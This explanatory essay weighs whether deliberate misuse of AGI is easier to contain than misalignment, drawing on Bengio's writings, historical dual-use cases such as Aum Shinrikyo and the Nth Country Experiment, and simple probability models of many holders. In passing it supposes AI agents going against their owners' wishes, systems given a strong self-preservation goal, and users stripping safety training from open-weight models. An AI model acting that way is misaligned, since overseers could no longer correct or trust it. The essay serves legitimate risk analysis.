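# Is misuse of AGI by malicious people easier to handle than other AI risks, and why does access to a recipe for AGI matter?

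## The claim that misuse is the easier problem, and Bengio's reply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, defines it as AI at the level of a human expert in basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in his field. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time on the dangers of the technology he helped create.

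One way to sort those dangers is by the source of the harmful intention. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist gets its help with a pathogen. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A very capable misaligned system could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. Of the two, only misuse has an obvious precedent, in dual-use fields such as nuclear physics and microbiology, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends as AI does.

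Some people conclude from the precedent that misuse is the easier problem. Their best argument starts with human attackers, whose motives police and courts have dealt with for centuries. Attackers have to buy things, talk to accomplices and live somewhere, which gives investigators something to find, and most of them want to survive, so threats work on them. Governments have already applied criminal law, export controls and military deterrence to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the worldwide catastrophe that many people feared has not come. Nobody has comparable experience with machines that pursue ends of their own. In a 2026 interview with the World Economic Forum, Bengio said older computers are a poor guide because they did what programmers told them to do, whereas current AI systems learn from experience. He compared their makers to people raising a tiger cub without knowing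 what kind of adult they will get.

Bengio accepts that misuse is the more familiar problem. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post from May 2023, he writes that the process by which a misaligned entity turns harmful is "not as known, simple and clear" as the one by which humans become bad actors. But he disputes that this familiarity makes misuse manageable.

### What "easier" can mean

Misuse may be easier to handle than misalignment because it needs less new science. Police can arrest criminals and governments can license laboratories without new discoveries, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will pursue what its makers intend. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because one defence against misuse is a model that refuses harmful requests, and reliable refusal is also an unsolved technical problem. In a June Bloomberg interview, *AI Scientist Bengio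 on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), Bengio grouped together models that help a user launch a cyberattack despite instructions not to and agents that go against their owners' wishes. In both cases, he said, developers are failing to make AI systems respect their safety instructions.

Misuse is also easier in the sense that institutions clearly have more experience with it than with other AI risks. Legislatures have written laws against it, police forces are trained to deal with it, and diplomats have negotiated arms treaties. This experience may or may not carry over to AGI.

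The word can also refer to the risk that remains after everyone has made a reasonable effort. Murder with a knife shows how much this can differ from the other two meanings. Preventing it takes no new science, and courts have always handled such cases, yet people still commit these murders every year. Societies live with that because each failure kills one person or a few. Smallpox, by contrast, required a new kind of medicine, the vaccine, but was eventually eradicated.

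Our familiarity with human offenders is good evidence about how much experience institutions have with misuse, and fair evidence about the science. It is poor evidence about how much risk remains, which depends on how often prevention fails and how much harm a single failure does. Bengio's reply is about the harm from a single failure.

### One or a few people with a recipe

Bengio's argument, in a post of May 2023, relies on the concept of a potentially rogue AI, which he defines as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers both a system that a murderer builds on purpose and one that a company builds by mistake.

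Bengio starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine with human-level learning. Such a machine would surpass people because computers can copy themselves, pool what the copies learn and read at enormous speed. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and those goals need not include human welfare. So once people know the principles of superintelligence (an AI smarter than humans across the board), someone could build a dangerous one. Bengio calls that knowledge the recipe.

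Bengio thinks the fastest route to catastrophe is for someone with the skill and means to build the system in order to destroy humanity or part of it. He names the usual sources of violence, including anger over injustice, hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults, sociopathy, and psychotic episodes. The damage such people do is now limited because they are fairly rare and, as individuals, almost never have the means to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. A public recipe for AGI would give them the means, though they would still be rare. An attacker would not even have to know how to destroy humanity, since he could ask the system to work that out. By contrast, a nuclear bomb requires huge capital and expertise, and one bomb destroys only a city or a region.

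This reasoning has two weak points. First, Bengio writes that knowledge of the recipe is "only a matter of time", but the claim he cites for this is only that someone could build a rogue AI as soon as the principles are known, so the timing needs separate support. The second is the word "means", because a recipe supplies knowledge, and a person who has the knowledge may still lack the computers. Bengio recognizes this and adds that the danger grows especially if code and hardware become accessible to many people. He expected that they would, because hardware prices were falling and open-source developers were doing much of the work on language models. The argument therefore depends on computing power being cheap or obtainable, and a critic should challenge that condition first.

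A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio took up the precedent directly. He has a sceptic object that humanity has already survived plenty of dangerous technologies. He answers first that survival is too low a standard. Nuclear detonations, other weapons and chemical pollution did widespread harm without ending the species, sometimes after close calls, and he argues that this harm was serious enough to justify prevention.

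Bengio's main answer is that a technology's danger depends on a combination of factors, including its power, its autonomy and how many people could use it. Nuclear weapons have immense power, but the materials are hard to get and very few people can operate the weapons. Hacking has lower barriers, since anyone can download software without a licence or an ethics check. A chat interface lowers them further, because the user no longer needs to program. His example of autonomy is Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that turned a chatbot into an agent with goals. Autonomy matters for misuse because large crimes have usually needed an organisation, whose members can refuse, defect or talk, and an autonomous system could do the work of many of them. AGI would rate high on all three factors if its developers or thieves let the recipe out. Bengio doesn't weight the factors here, though elsewhere in the FAQ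 he offers a formula for multiplying the probabilities involved.

The sceptic in the FAQ then asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio points to history's genocides and ruinous wars, and to Chaos-GPT, an agent that someone had instructed, as a joke, to do that. Most people may be decent, he says, but "it is sufficient that a few of them" get hold of a very dangerous technology. The historical examples don't fully support his argument. Genocides and wars are the work of states, armies and crowds, so they show that malice exists at scale but not how many individuals would attempt mass killing alone. History could hardly show that, because individuals never had the means. The number of people who would try is unknown, and it would have to be extremely small for the remaining risk to be small.

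### The Munk Debate

Munk Debates held a public debate on this disagreement, the *Munk Dialogue on AI*, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

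Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023) includes a table of the four debaters' positions as he understood them. One row covers whether malicious people using AI pose an existential risk. Bengio and Tegmark said yes. LeCun said no because the good guys will have superior AI, and Mitchell said no because AI will not make existing threats much worse. Von Wendt calls himself heavily biased towards Bengio's side. In the comments, Bengio asked for a correction to a different row, where von Wendt had entered Bengio's figure of 10 to 50 per cent for the arrival of superhuman AI as the risk of catastrophe. Bengio raised no objection to the row on malicious users.

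Mitchell's denial is wrong if AI gives attackers new abilities, but LeCun's can still be right in that case, as long as defenders gain at least as much. LeCun also dismissed rogue AI on the grounds that people will not build unsafe AI. That argument doesn't apply to misuse, because the malicious person Bengio worries about wants an unsafe system.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they were open to changing their minds. The first result afterwards was 61 to 39, but Munk Debates later posted a tally of 64 to 36. The blog Global Nerdy reported that the opponents had won by gaining 4 per cent of the vote, although a clear majority still sided with Bengio and Tegmark. These numbers are weak evidence. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email, and it is not known how many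 people replied. A shift this small may only reflect who answered. The audience also voted on existential threats from AI in general, not on malicious users specifically.

### Bengio's view from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Bengio argued that even if researchers learned how to control a superintelligent system, the world would still lack institutions to stop a person, a company or a government from abusing it. He called the task of creating those institutions and preventing accidents everywhere the coordination problem. With perfect coordination, he added, solving the control problem would not be strictly necessary, because everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments. He compared publishing the recipe for an AGI, meaning its algorithms and parameters, to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and wrote that anyone who thought it obvious that the sequence should not be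 published should think twice about publishing the recipe. He allowed that openly releasing the AI systems of 2024 might well do more good than harm, because it helped safety researchers and the systems did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

In his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio applied the point to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He said that once such models have dangerous capabilities, it is impossible to keep bad actors from using them, because a user can delete the lines of code that impose safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training. He added that some people might want humanity to disappear, and with a powerful enough model they would only have to give it the right instructions. He noted that models that powerful had not yet been released.

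By 2026 Bengio was citing actual events. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. In June he told Bloomberg that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had disproved the common industry view that AI would never be powerful enough for third parties to endanger society with it, and that companies could regulate themselves as they do with any ordinary technology. He expected Chinese models to reach the same level in 6 or 12 months. Mythos is strong evidence against the industry view but weaker evidence for the catastrophe he described in 2023, since even severe damage to computer networks falls far short of the death of a large part of humanity.

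In *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), another Bloomberg interviewer asked Bengio the same day whether AI is like missiles and nuclear weapons, so that mutual deterrence will follow once everyone is proficient. Bengio agreed that there are analogies but said a big difference was the incentives, which push AI companies to go faster and neglect safety. He did not address deterrence itself. A threat of retaliation works on an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose, which describes governments well but not a person who wants everyone dead. The point about governments fits Bengio's remark to Transformer that countries managed nuclear risks by agreeing on rules that also bound their rivals.

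His ranking of the dangers has also changed. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that a small group using AI to build a lasting dictatorship is probably even more likely than loss of control. He now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control, through a design he calls Scientist AI, which he believes will come with mathematical guarantees of honesty. These guarantees cover what an AI does of its own accord but not what bad people do with it, and somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". Interviewer Rob Wiblin wrote in his summary that Bengio said both catastrophic misuse and concentration of power may be more likely than accidental loss of control, but in the conversation Bengio made that comparison only for concentration of power. A would-be dictator does misuse AI in the broad sense, but he needs a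 different kind of access from a lone killer, and different measures would stop him. The ranking also depends on a design that nobody has yet built at full scale.

### The questions to settle

Anyone who wants to judge whether misuse is the easier problem has to answer several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. What made earlier dual-use technologies manageable, and does AGI share those features? If containment worked because uranium is scarce, it offers no comfort about something people can copy.
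2. How many people would have access, what fraction of them would attempt mass harm, and how often would an attempt succeed?
3. What exactly does a recipe for AGI contain, how does it spread, and what would its holder still lack? Bengio's argument weakens considerably if large amounts of computing power remain necessary and governments can trace them.
4. How much do AI systems already add to what attackers can do, and do defenders gain as much? Mitchell's objection and LeCun's both turn on this.
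5. Could governments and companies keep a dangerous system from every person who would use it for slaughter, and what would that cost in freedom and in concentrated power?
6. With the same meaning of "easier" applied to both, how does misuse compare with loss of control?

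## What made earlier dual-use technologies manageable

German chemists made the first nerve agents in the 1930s and discovered nuclear fission in 1938. By then, microbiologists had been growing deadly bacteria for half a century. Yet no individual has used any of these sciences to kill on the scale of a war or a plague. Whether AGI can be expected to follow the same pattern depends on why no one has done so.

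Five features account for most of the difference between one dangerous technology and another:

- Scarce materials: an attacker may need something that is hard to make and that governments can watch.
- Tacit skill: this is know-how that people get from practice and from working beside experts, and that is hard to learn from text.
- Detectability: preparations may leave signs that police or inspectors can find in time.
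- Limits on damage: a single use may destroy a building, a city or much more.
- Deterrence: fear of punishment or retaliation may restrain whoever holds the technology.

Nuclear weapons are the easiest to contain because all five features help to some degree. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide. The damage from each bomb has a limit, and the governments that own such weapons fear retaliation. Chemical weapons are harder to contain because many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. But a poison doesn't multiply, so it harms only the people exposed to it.

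Microbes multiply, so an attacker needs only a small sample, and the equipment for growing them looks much like ordinary laboratory equipment. A contagious microbe could also spread far beyond where it was released. Bengio noted in 2023 that individuals could already order new proteins, or microbes carrying new DNA, whose potential as weapons even a biologist would have trouble judging. The main protections left are control over the most dangerous strains and the need for practical skills that are hard to teach in writing.

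Computer intrusion has almost none of these barriers. An attacker needs a computer, can download tools that automate much of the skilled work, and can operate from a country that won't extradite them. Governments never contained hacking as they contained nuclear weapons. Societies live with it because a single intrusion usually causes theft or disruption rather than deaths, and the victims can repair their systems. Of the four technologies, hacking is the most like AI in how easily it spreads.

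### A bomb design from open literature

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, set out to learn how close a newcomer could get to such a weapon with knowledge alone. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to speak of an "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of states would follow. The laboratory called its project the Nth Country Experiment and gave the work to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the three had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

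According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US records, the physicists could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They and their supervising committee could communicate only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. They had to design a bomb that a small country could build in small numbers and that would change its standing with other countries. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final draft, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The laboratory later told them that the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

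Three people produced the design, but making the plutonium would have taken several hundred. C. R. Henry, who estimated the project's costs for the imaginary country, found that plutonium was the main expense. It would require a reactor and processing plants, costing about $60 million at the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and salaries. A government could afford that, but a lone murderer could not, and hundreds of employees are hard to keep secret. Robert Fulton wrote in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memo announcing a session for State Department officials, that the results had fairly serious implications for export control. This makes sense if the ideas are already public and newcomers lack only the goods.

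Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment is evidence about design but not manufacture. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, an advantage the wartime scientists at Los Alamos didn't have.

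Decades later, Selden said that a terrorist group could certainly build a nuclear weapon if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources. Such a group might steal its plutonium or uranium and avoid the cost of a reactor. Keeping these materials out of reach therefore depends on guarding and tracking them carefully, as well as on how hard they are to produce.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government tried to stop the spread of a weapon recipe by suing *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of weapon designs. Robert Warren, the federal judge, blocked the article with a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 28 March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. The Progressive* describes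 this as one of the few American court decisions to stop a story before publication.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, disagreed, writing that recognising and assembling them takes expertise, and that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. But he did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because building one takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists.

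Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by sparing it dead ends. For example, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of how the neutrons from one fission cause others. The idea now seems elementary, but no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

Warren sided with the government for a reason similar to Bengio's point about the harm that a single failure can do. A wrong ruling against the government could help bring about nuclear annihilation, which nobody could reverse, whereas later judges and lawmakers could restore the press freedom lost to a wrong ruling against the magazine. But this reasoning would justify censoring almost anything with a conceivable link to annihilation, unless the judge also considers how much publication raises the probability of annihilation. Warren had found only that the article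 might speed up a country's weapons programme.

The injunction ended that September, when the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. *The Progressive* published the article in November. Warren had counted five countries with hydrogen bombs. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and experts dispute India's claim.

Secrecy failed, but the hydrogen bomb still stayed out of private hands. It needs a fission bomb to set it off, so anyone who wants to build one must first get plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody outside the governments concerned can tell whether the article helped one of their programmes, so the case doesn't show that publication was harmless.

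In a brief to the court, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, giving recombinant DNA as its example. People would not need a reactor to use a biological recipe.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest real case to the attacker in Bengio's argument. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and later decided the cult should hasten it. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, offices in three other countries and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. It bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium and sent members to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

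On 20 March 1995 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. According to Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. This was a tiny fraction of the toll Asahara wanted.

The cult had tried biological weapons first. In 1990 and again in 1993, Aum sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one appears to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Much of what outsiders know about this effort comes from interviews with members, some on death row, for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Philipp Bleek, who contributed to that study early on, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

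Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either microbe. He adds that it would probably have failed even with one, because it lacked the skill to grow the organisms and spread them effectively. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical skill with bacteria.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview study, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make chemical weapons by following the recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's record fits this, since it killed people with its nerve agent but not with its microbes.

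The police hindered Aum's weapons programme but did not stop it. Aum did not order microbes from legitimate collections, presumably because it feared investigators would trace the purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992. The next year, neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

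Researchers disagree about what the cult's failure shows. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with so much money, staff and motivation failed, mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many had claimed. Asahara, the cult's leader, went further and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts. Bleek blames the cult's incompetence as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks a later group might be less inept.

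One case can't settle this disagreement, but it shows where AGI could matter. An expert adviser might have told the cult that its material was harmless, but it is much less certain that the members could then have done the laboratory work properly.

### How AGI compares

Unlike a bomb or a germ, AGI doesn't kill anyone directly. Somebody has to apply it to something else, such as a laboratory, a computer network or a group of people open to persuasion. The table compares AGI with the four older technologies, assuming the recipe for AGI is public. The ratings are rough judgements.

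| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Computer intrusion | AGI with a public recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Strong barrier: plutonium or enriched uranium | Partial barrier: many ingredients have civilian uses | Weak barrier once someone has a dangerous strain | Almost none | None for the software; computing power to train and run it |
| Tacit skill | High for manufacture, lower for design | Moderate: trained people can follow a recipe | High: Aum lacked it | Falling, as tools do more of the work | Possibly low, because the system may supply the skill itself |
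| Detectability | High: large plants and many employees | Moderate: purchases and production sites | Low: the work resembles ordinary science | Low before the attack | Low for a copy on ordinary machines, high for a very large data centre |
| Limit on the damage of one use | A city or region | The people the poison reaches | Little or none if the germ is contagious | Usually theft or disruption | None known; depends on what the system can do and control |
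| Deterrence | Strong against governments | Strong against governments, weak against cults | Strong against governments, weak against cults | Weak: attackers hide or live abroad | Works on governments and companies, not on someone who wants everyone dead |

AGI differs from nuclear weapons most in the materials it requires. Copying software costs almost nothing, so governments could not guard a public recipe as they guard plutonium. The main physical input left is computing power, and how well it works as a barrier depends on how much of it a dangerous system needs.

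AI may weaken tacit skill as a barrier in a way no earlier technology has. A printed design doesn't help with the steps its author left out, but an AI system can answer questions about them and suggest changes based on a photograph of a failed experiment. Bengio's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so the manual part of the skill could remain a barrier. A user might get around that by hiring assistants or a commercial laboratory, though this would also leave more evidence for investigators.

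Some of the barriers that made earlier dual-use technologies manageable would remain even if attackers had AGI. For example, an AGI cannot produce plutonium just by answering a prompt, which is a good reason to expect AGI to add less danger in nuclear weapons than elsewhere. This is less reassuring about misuse overall, because an attacker with general-purpose help can look for whichever route has the weakest barriers.

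### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known argument that experience with older technologies will carry over to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology and expect it to follow well-established patterns unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

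They argue that a model has little information about whether its user intends harm. A criminal who wants to steal passwords with fake emails can request each part of the job separately, and a persuasive message looks the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. They conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be brittle, and that the main defences should be where attacks reach their targets, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

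One proposal for biological weapons is for governments to restrict dangerous materials and equipment. Its supporters say information about such weapons is already online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and defences against existing terrorists will also work against terrorists who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Bengio that the recipe spreads easily, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, any attempt to limit who has such models would require increasingly harsh measures. It would also leave society badly exposed if a model leaked. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

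They restated this in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. They also separate misuse from their better-known claim that organisations adopt new technology slowly. An attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so slow adoption does not protect against misuse.

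The optimism about misuse comes largely from experience with computer security. When computer worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The remedy was for companies to pay people to report flaws, test their software automatically and get better at patching it, not to restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they are used mainly for defence.

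Narayanan and Kapoor also cite encryption. The US government tried to restrict it and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. The restrictions eventually ended, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

The worms are a good precedent for hacking, where one attack does limited damage and the victims learn from it, but a poor one for a weapon whose first successful use could kill millions, because recovery cannot undo those deaths. Encryption is an even weaker precedent, since its main use is to protect people. In biology, the argument relies on attackers still needing materials, equipment and tacit know-how, and an expert-level AI might provide the know-how. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition even in computer security, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended targets.

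Critics have also challenged the wider theory. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of a technology, not the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals' slow uptake of AI tools for predicting sepsis. In response, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The same reasoning applies to criminals, who don't need an institution's approval to use AI.

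The group's main objection is a forecast that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and soon exceed the limits that the continuity argument assumes. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, raises the same possibility more tentatively. He admires the original essay and its examples of attack and defence reaching a new balance, such as guns and armour, but writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". A critic who rejects these forecasts can still accept the logical point in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that gradual effects would not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

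Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. They use this point against people who estimate the probability of human extinction, and it applies equally to anyone who uses the nuclear record to judge how safe AGI will be. Their view may still be a sensible default for policy, but it can't show that a rare and enormous disaster is unlikely.

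### Survivorship and near misses

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. Suppose a technology carried a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Humanity would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 80 years. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, that figure would be about 99 per cent. Survivors would see the same perfect record in both cases. Even if we treat survival as ordinary evidence, it is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the two risks differ a hundredfold.

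The bias matters much less for smaller disasters. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence that individuals could not easily carry them out with the technology they had, but it doesn't show what they could do with AGI.

Near misses can also mislead when people count them as proof of control. By the start of 1994, the cult Aum had repeatedly carried out biological attacks in Japan, and the police were holding samples that nobody had tested. The attacks had no known victims because the cult was incompetent. Someone who credited the police instead might have underestimated the danger from a more competent attacker.

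A near miss is evidence of control only if whatever stopped the attack would also stop a better attacker. A shortage of plutonium would. But a better attacker might obtain the microbe that a cult failed to get. Bleek warns that failed attacks may be followed by more successful ones. After Aum's biological weapons failed, the cult put its effort into sarin and carried out more successful attacks.

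## How to estimate the risk when many people hold a very powerful weapon

The risk depends on how much harm each successful attack does, as well as on how many attacks the police stop. Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed without policing and the police stop 99 per cent of them, so one a year still succeeds. If that attack kills 100 people, 100 people die each year, which a society can survive. If it kills ten million, ten million people die each year, even though the police stop the same share of attacks.

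To keep deaths from the deadlier weapon to an average of 100 a year over a very long period, the police would have to stop all but one in ten million attacks. At 100 attempts a year, that allows one success every 100,000 years, so nobody could tell from experience whether a police force was that good.

Fewer people would try to kill ten million people than would try to kill 100. But the deadlier weapon kills 100,000 times as many people, so attempts would have to fall 100,000-fold, from 100 a year to one every thousand years, to keep expected deaths the same. If attempts fell only to one a year, the same police would still miss one each century, for an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Whether a more powerful weapon raises expected deaths therefore depends on how fast people's willingness to attack falls as the death toll rises.

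### The chance that at least one person attacks

Let N be the number of people who hold a weapon, and p the chance that any one of them attacks with it in a given year. Each holder has a chance of 1 − p of not attacking. If the holders decide independently of one another, the chance that none of them attacks is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore:

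1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million holders and a p of one in a million, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent, even though the average is one attack a year, because some years have several attacks and others have none. With a thousand holders and the same p, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

| Chance that one holder attacks in a year (p) | At least one attack, a thousand holders | At least one attack, a million holders |
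|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When N times p is well below one, the chance of an attack is almost equal to N times p, so halving the number of holders roughly halves the risk. When N times p is far above one, an attack is nearly certain and may remain so even after a large cut in the number of holders.

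### Bengio's poll

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio asked experts to estimate the probability of each of four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation. He uses "superhuman AI" to mean an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
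- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

Writing PA for the probability of A, and so on, he estimates the risk of catastrophe as:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

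The middle factor has the same form as the formula for many holders. The chance that nobody does B is 1 − PB, and the chance that nobody does C is 1 − PC. Multiplying these gives the chance that neither happens, provided B and C are independent once A is true. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance that at least one of them happens. For example, suppose an expert answers 50 per cent for A, 60 for B, 50 for C and 90 for D. The middle factor is 80 per cent, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. (These answers are invented.)

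Bengio recommends multiplying each expert's probabilities together, then averaging the products across many experts. The order matters. For example, two experts might both consider B certain, while one puts 90 per cent each on A and on the defences failing, and the other puts 10 per cent on each. Their products are 81 per cent and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. Averaging their answers before multiplying would give only 25 per cent, because it ignores that the same expert is pessimistic about both.

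The number of people with access affects the product through B and C, which both concern what "someone on Earth" will do. Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This holds in the example of a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, where cutting their number to a thousand lowers the risk from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It also holds for the invented answers above, where the same cut lowers the risk about 500-fold, from 4 per cent to 0.008 per cent, if each holder is equally likely to do B or C.

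But it fails when individual holders are more dangerous. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking in a given year, the same thousandfold cut lowers the chance of an attack that year only from near certainty to 9.5 per cent.

Even then, Bengio's remark can hold if defences are good. A million such holders would launch about 100 attacks a year. If defenders stop each one with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one gets through is again 63 per cent, and it again falls to 0.1 per cent if there are only a thousand holders. Bengio's single number for D doesn't capture this, because defences that can handle one attempt may not handle 100. His remark is therefore more reliable where defenders stop nearly every attack than where one attempt is usually enough.

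Restricting access also delays the first attack. With a p of one in 10,000, the first attack would come after about four days on average if a million people held the weapon, and after about ten years if a thousand did. Defenders could use those years to prepare, even if an attack would still be likely eventually.

All these figures assume that the thousand people who keep access are typical of the million. The risk might be lower if a company screens its staff, but it would be higher if determined people can evade the restriction. Suppose the whole danger comes from 100 people among the million, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a year. The chance of at least one attack that year is then 63 per cent. If a restriction cuts access a thousandfold, but five of those 100 people steal a copy, the chance is still about 5 per cent.

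### Joy's warning and Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made a similar argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in Wired in April 2000. According to The Register (2000), his main concern was that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics could produce destructive things that copy themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the essay's central passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Joy wrote that older weapons required rare materials or large-scale activities, but individuals and small groups could abuse newer technologies without either. He called this "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

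Joy also wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*), a phrase that would suit a public recipe for AGI. He thought scientists had started discussing nuclear arms control about 15 years too late and were late again. His remedy was to give up whole areas of technology, which Amodei rejects as too pessimistic. More than 25 years later, nobody has carried out the kind of attack Joy feared. But Joy's condition was that the means be within everyone's reach, and this is not yet met, because Amodei says that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise.

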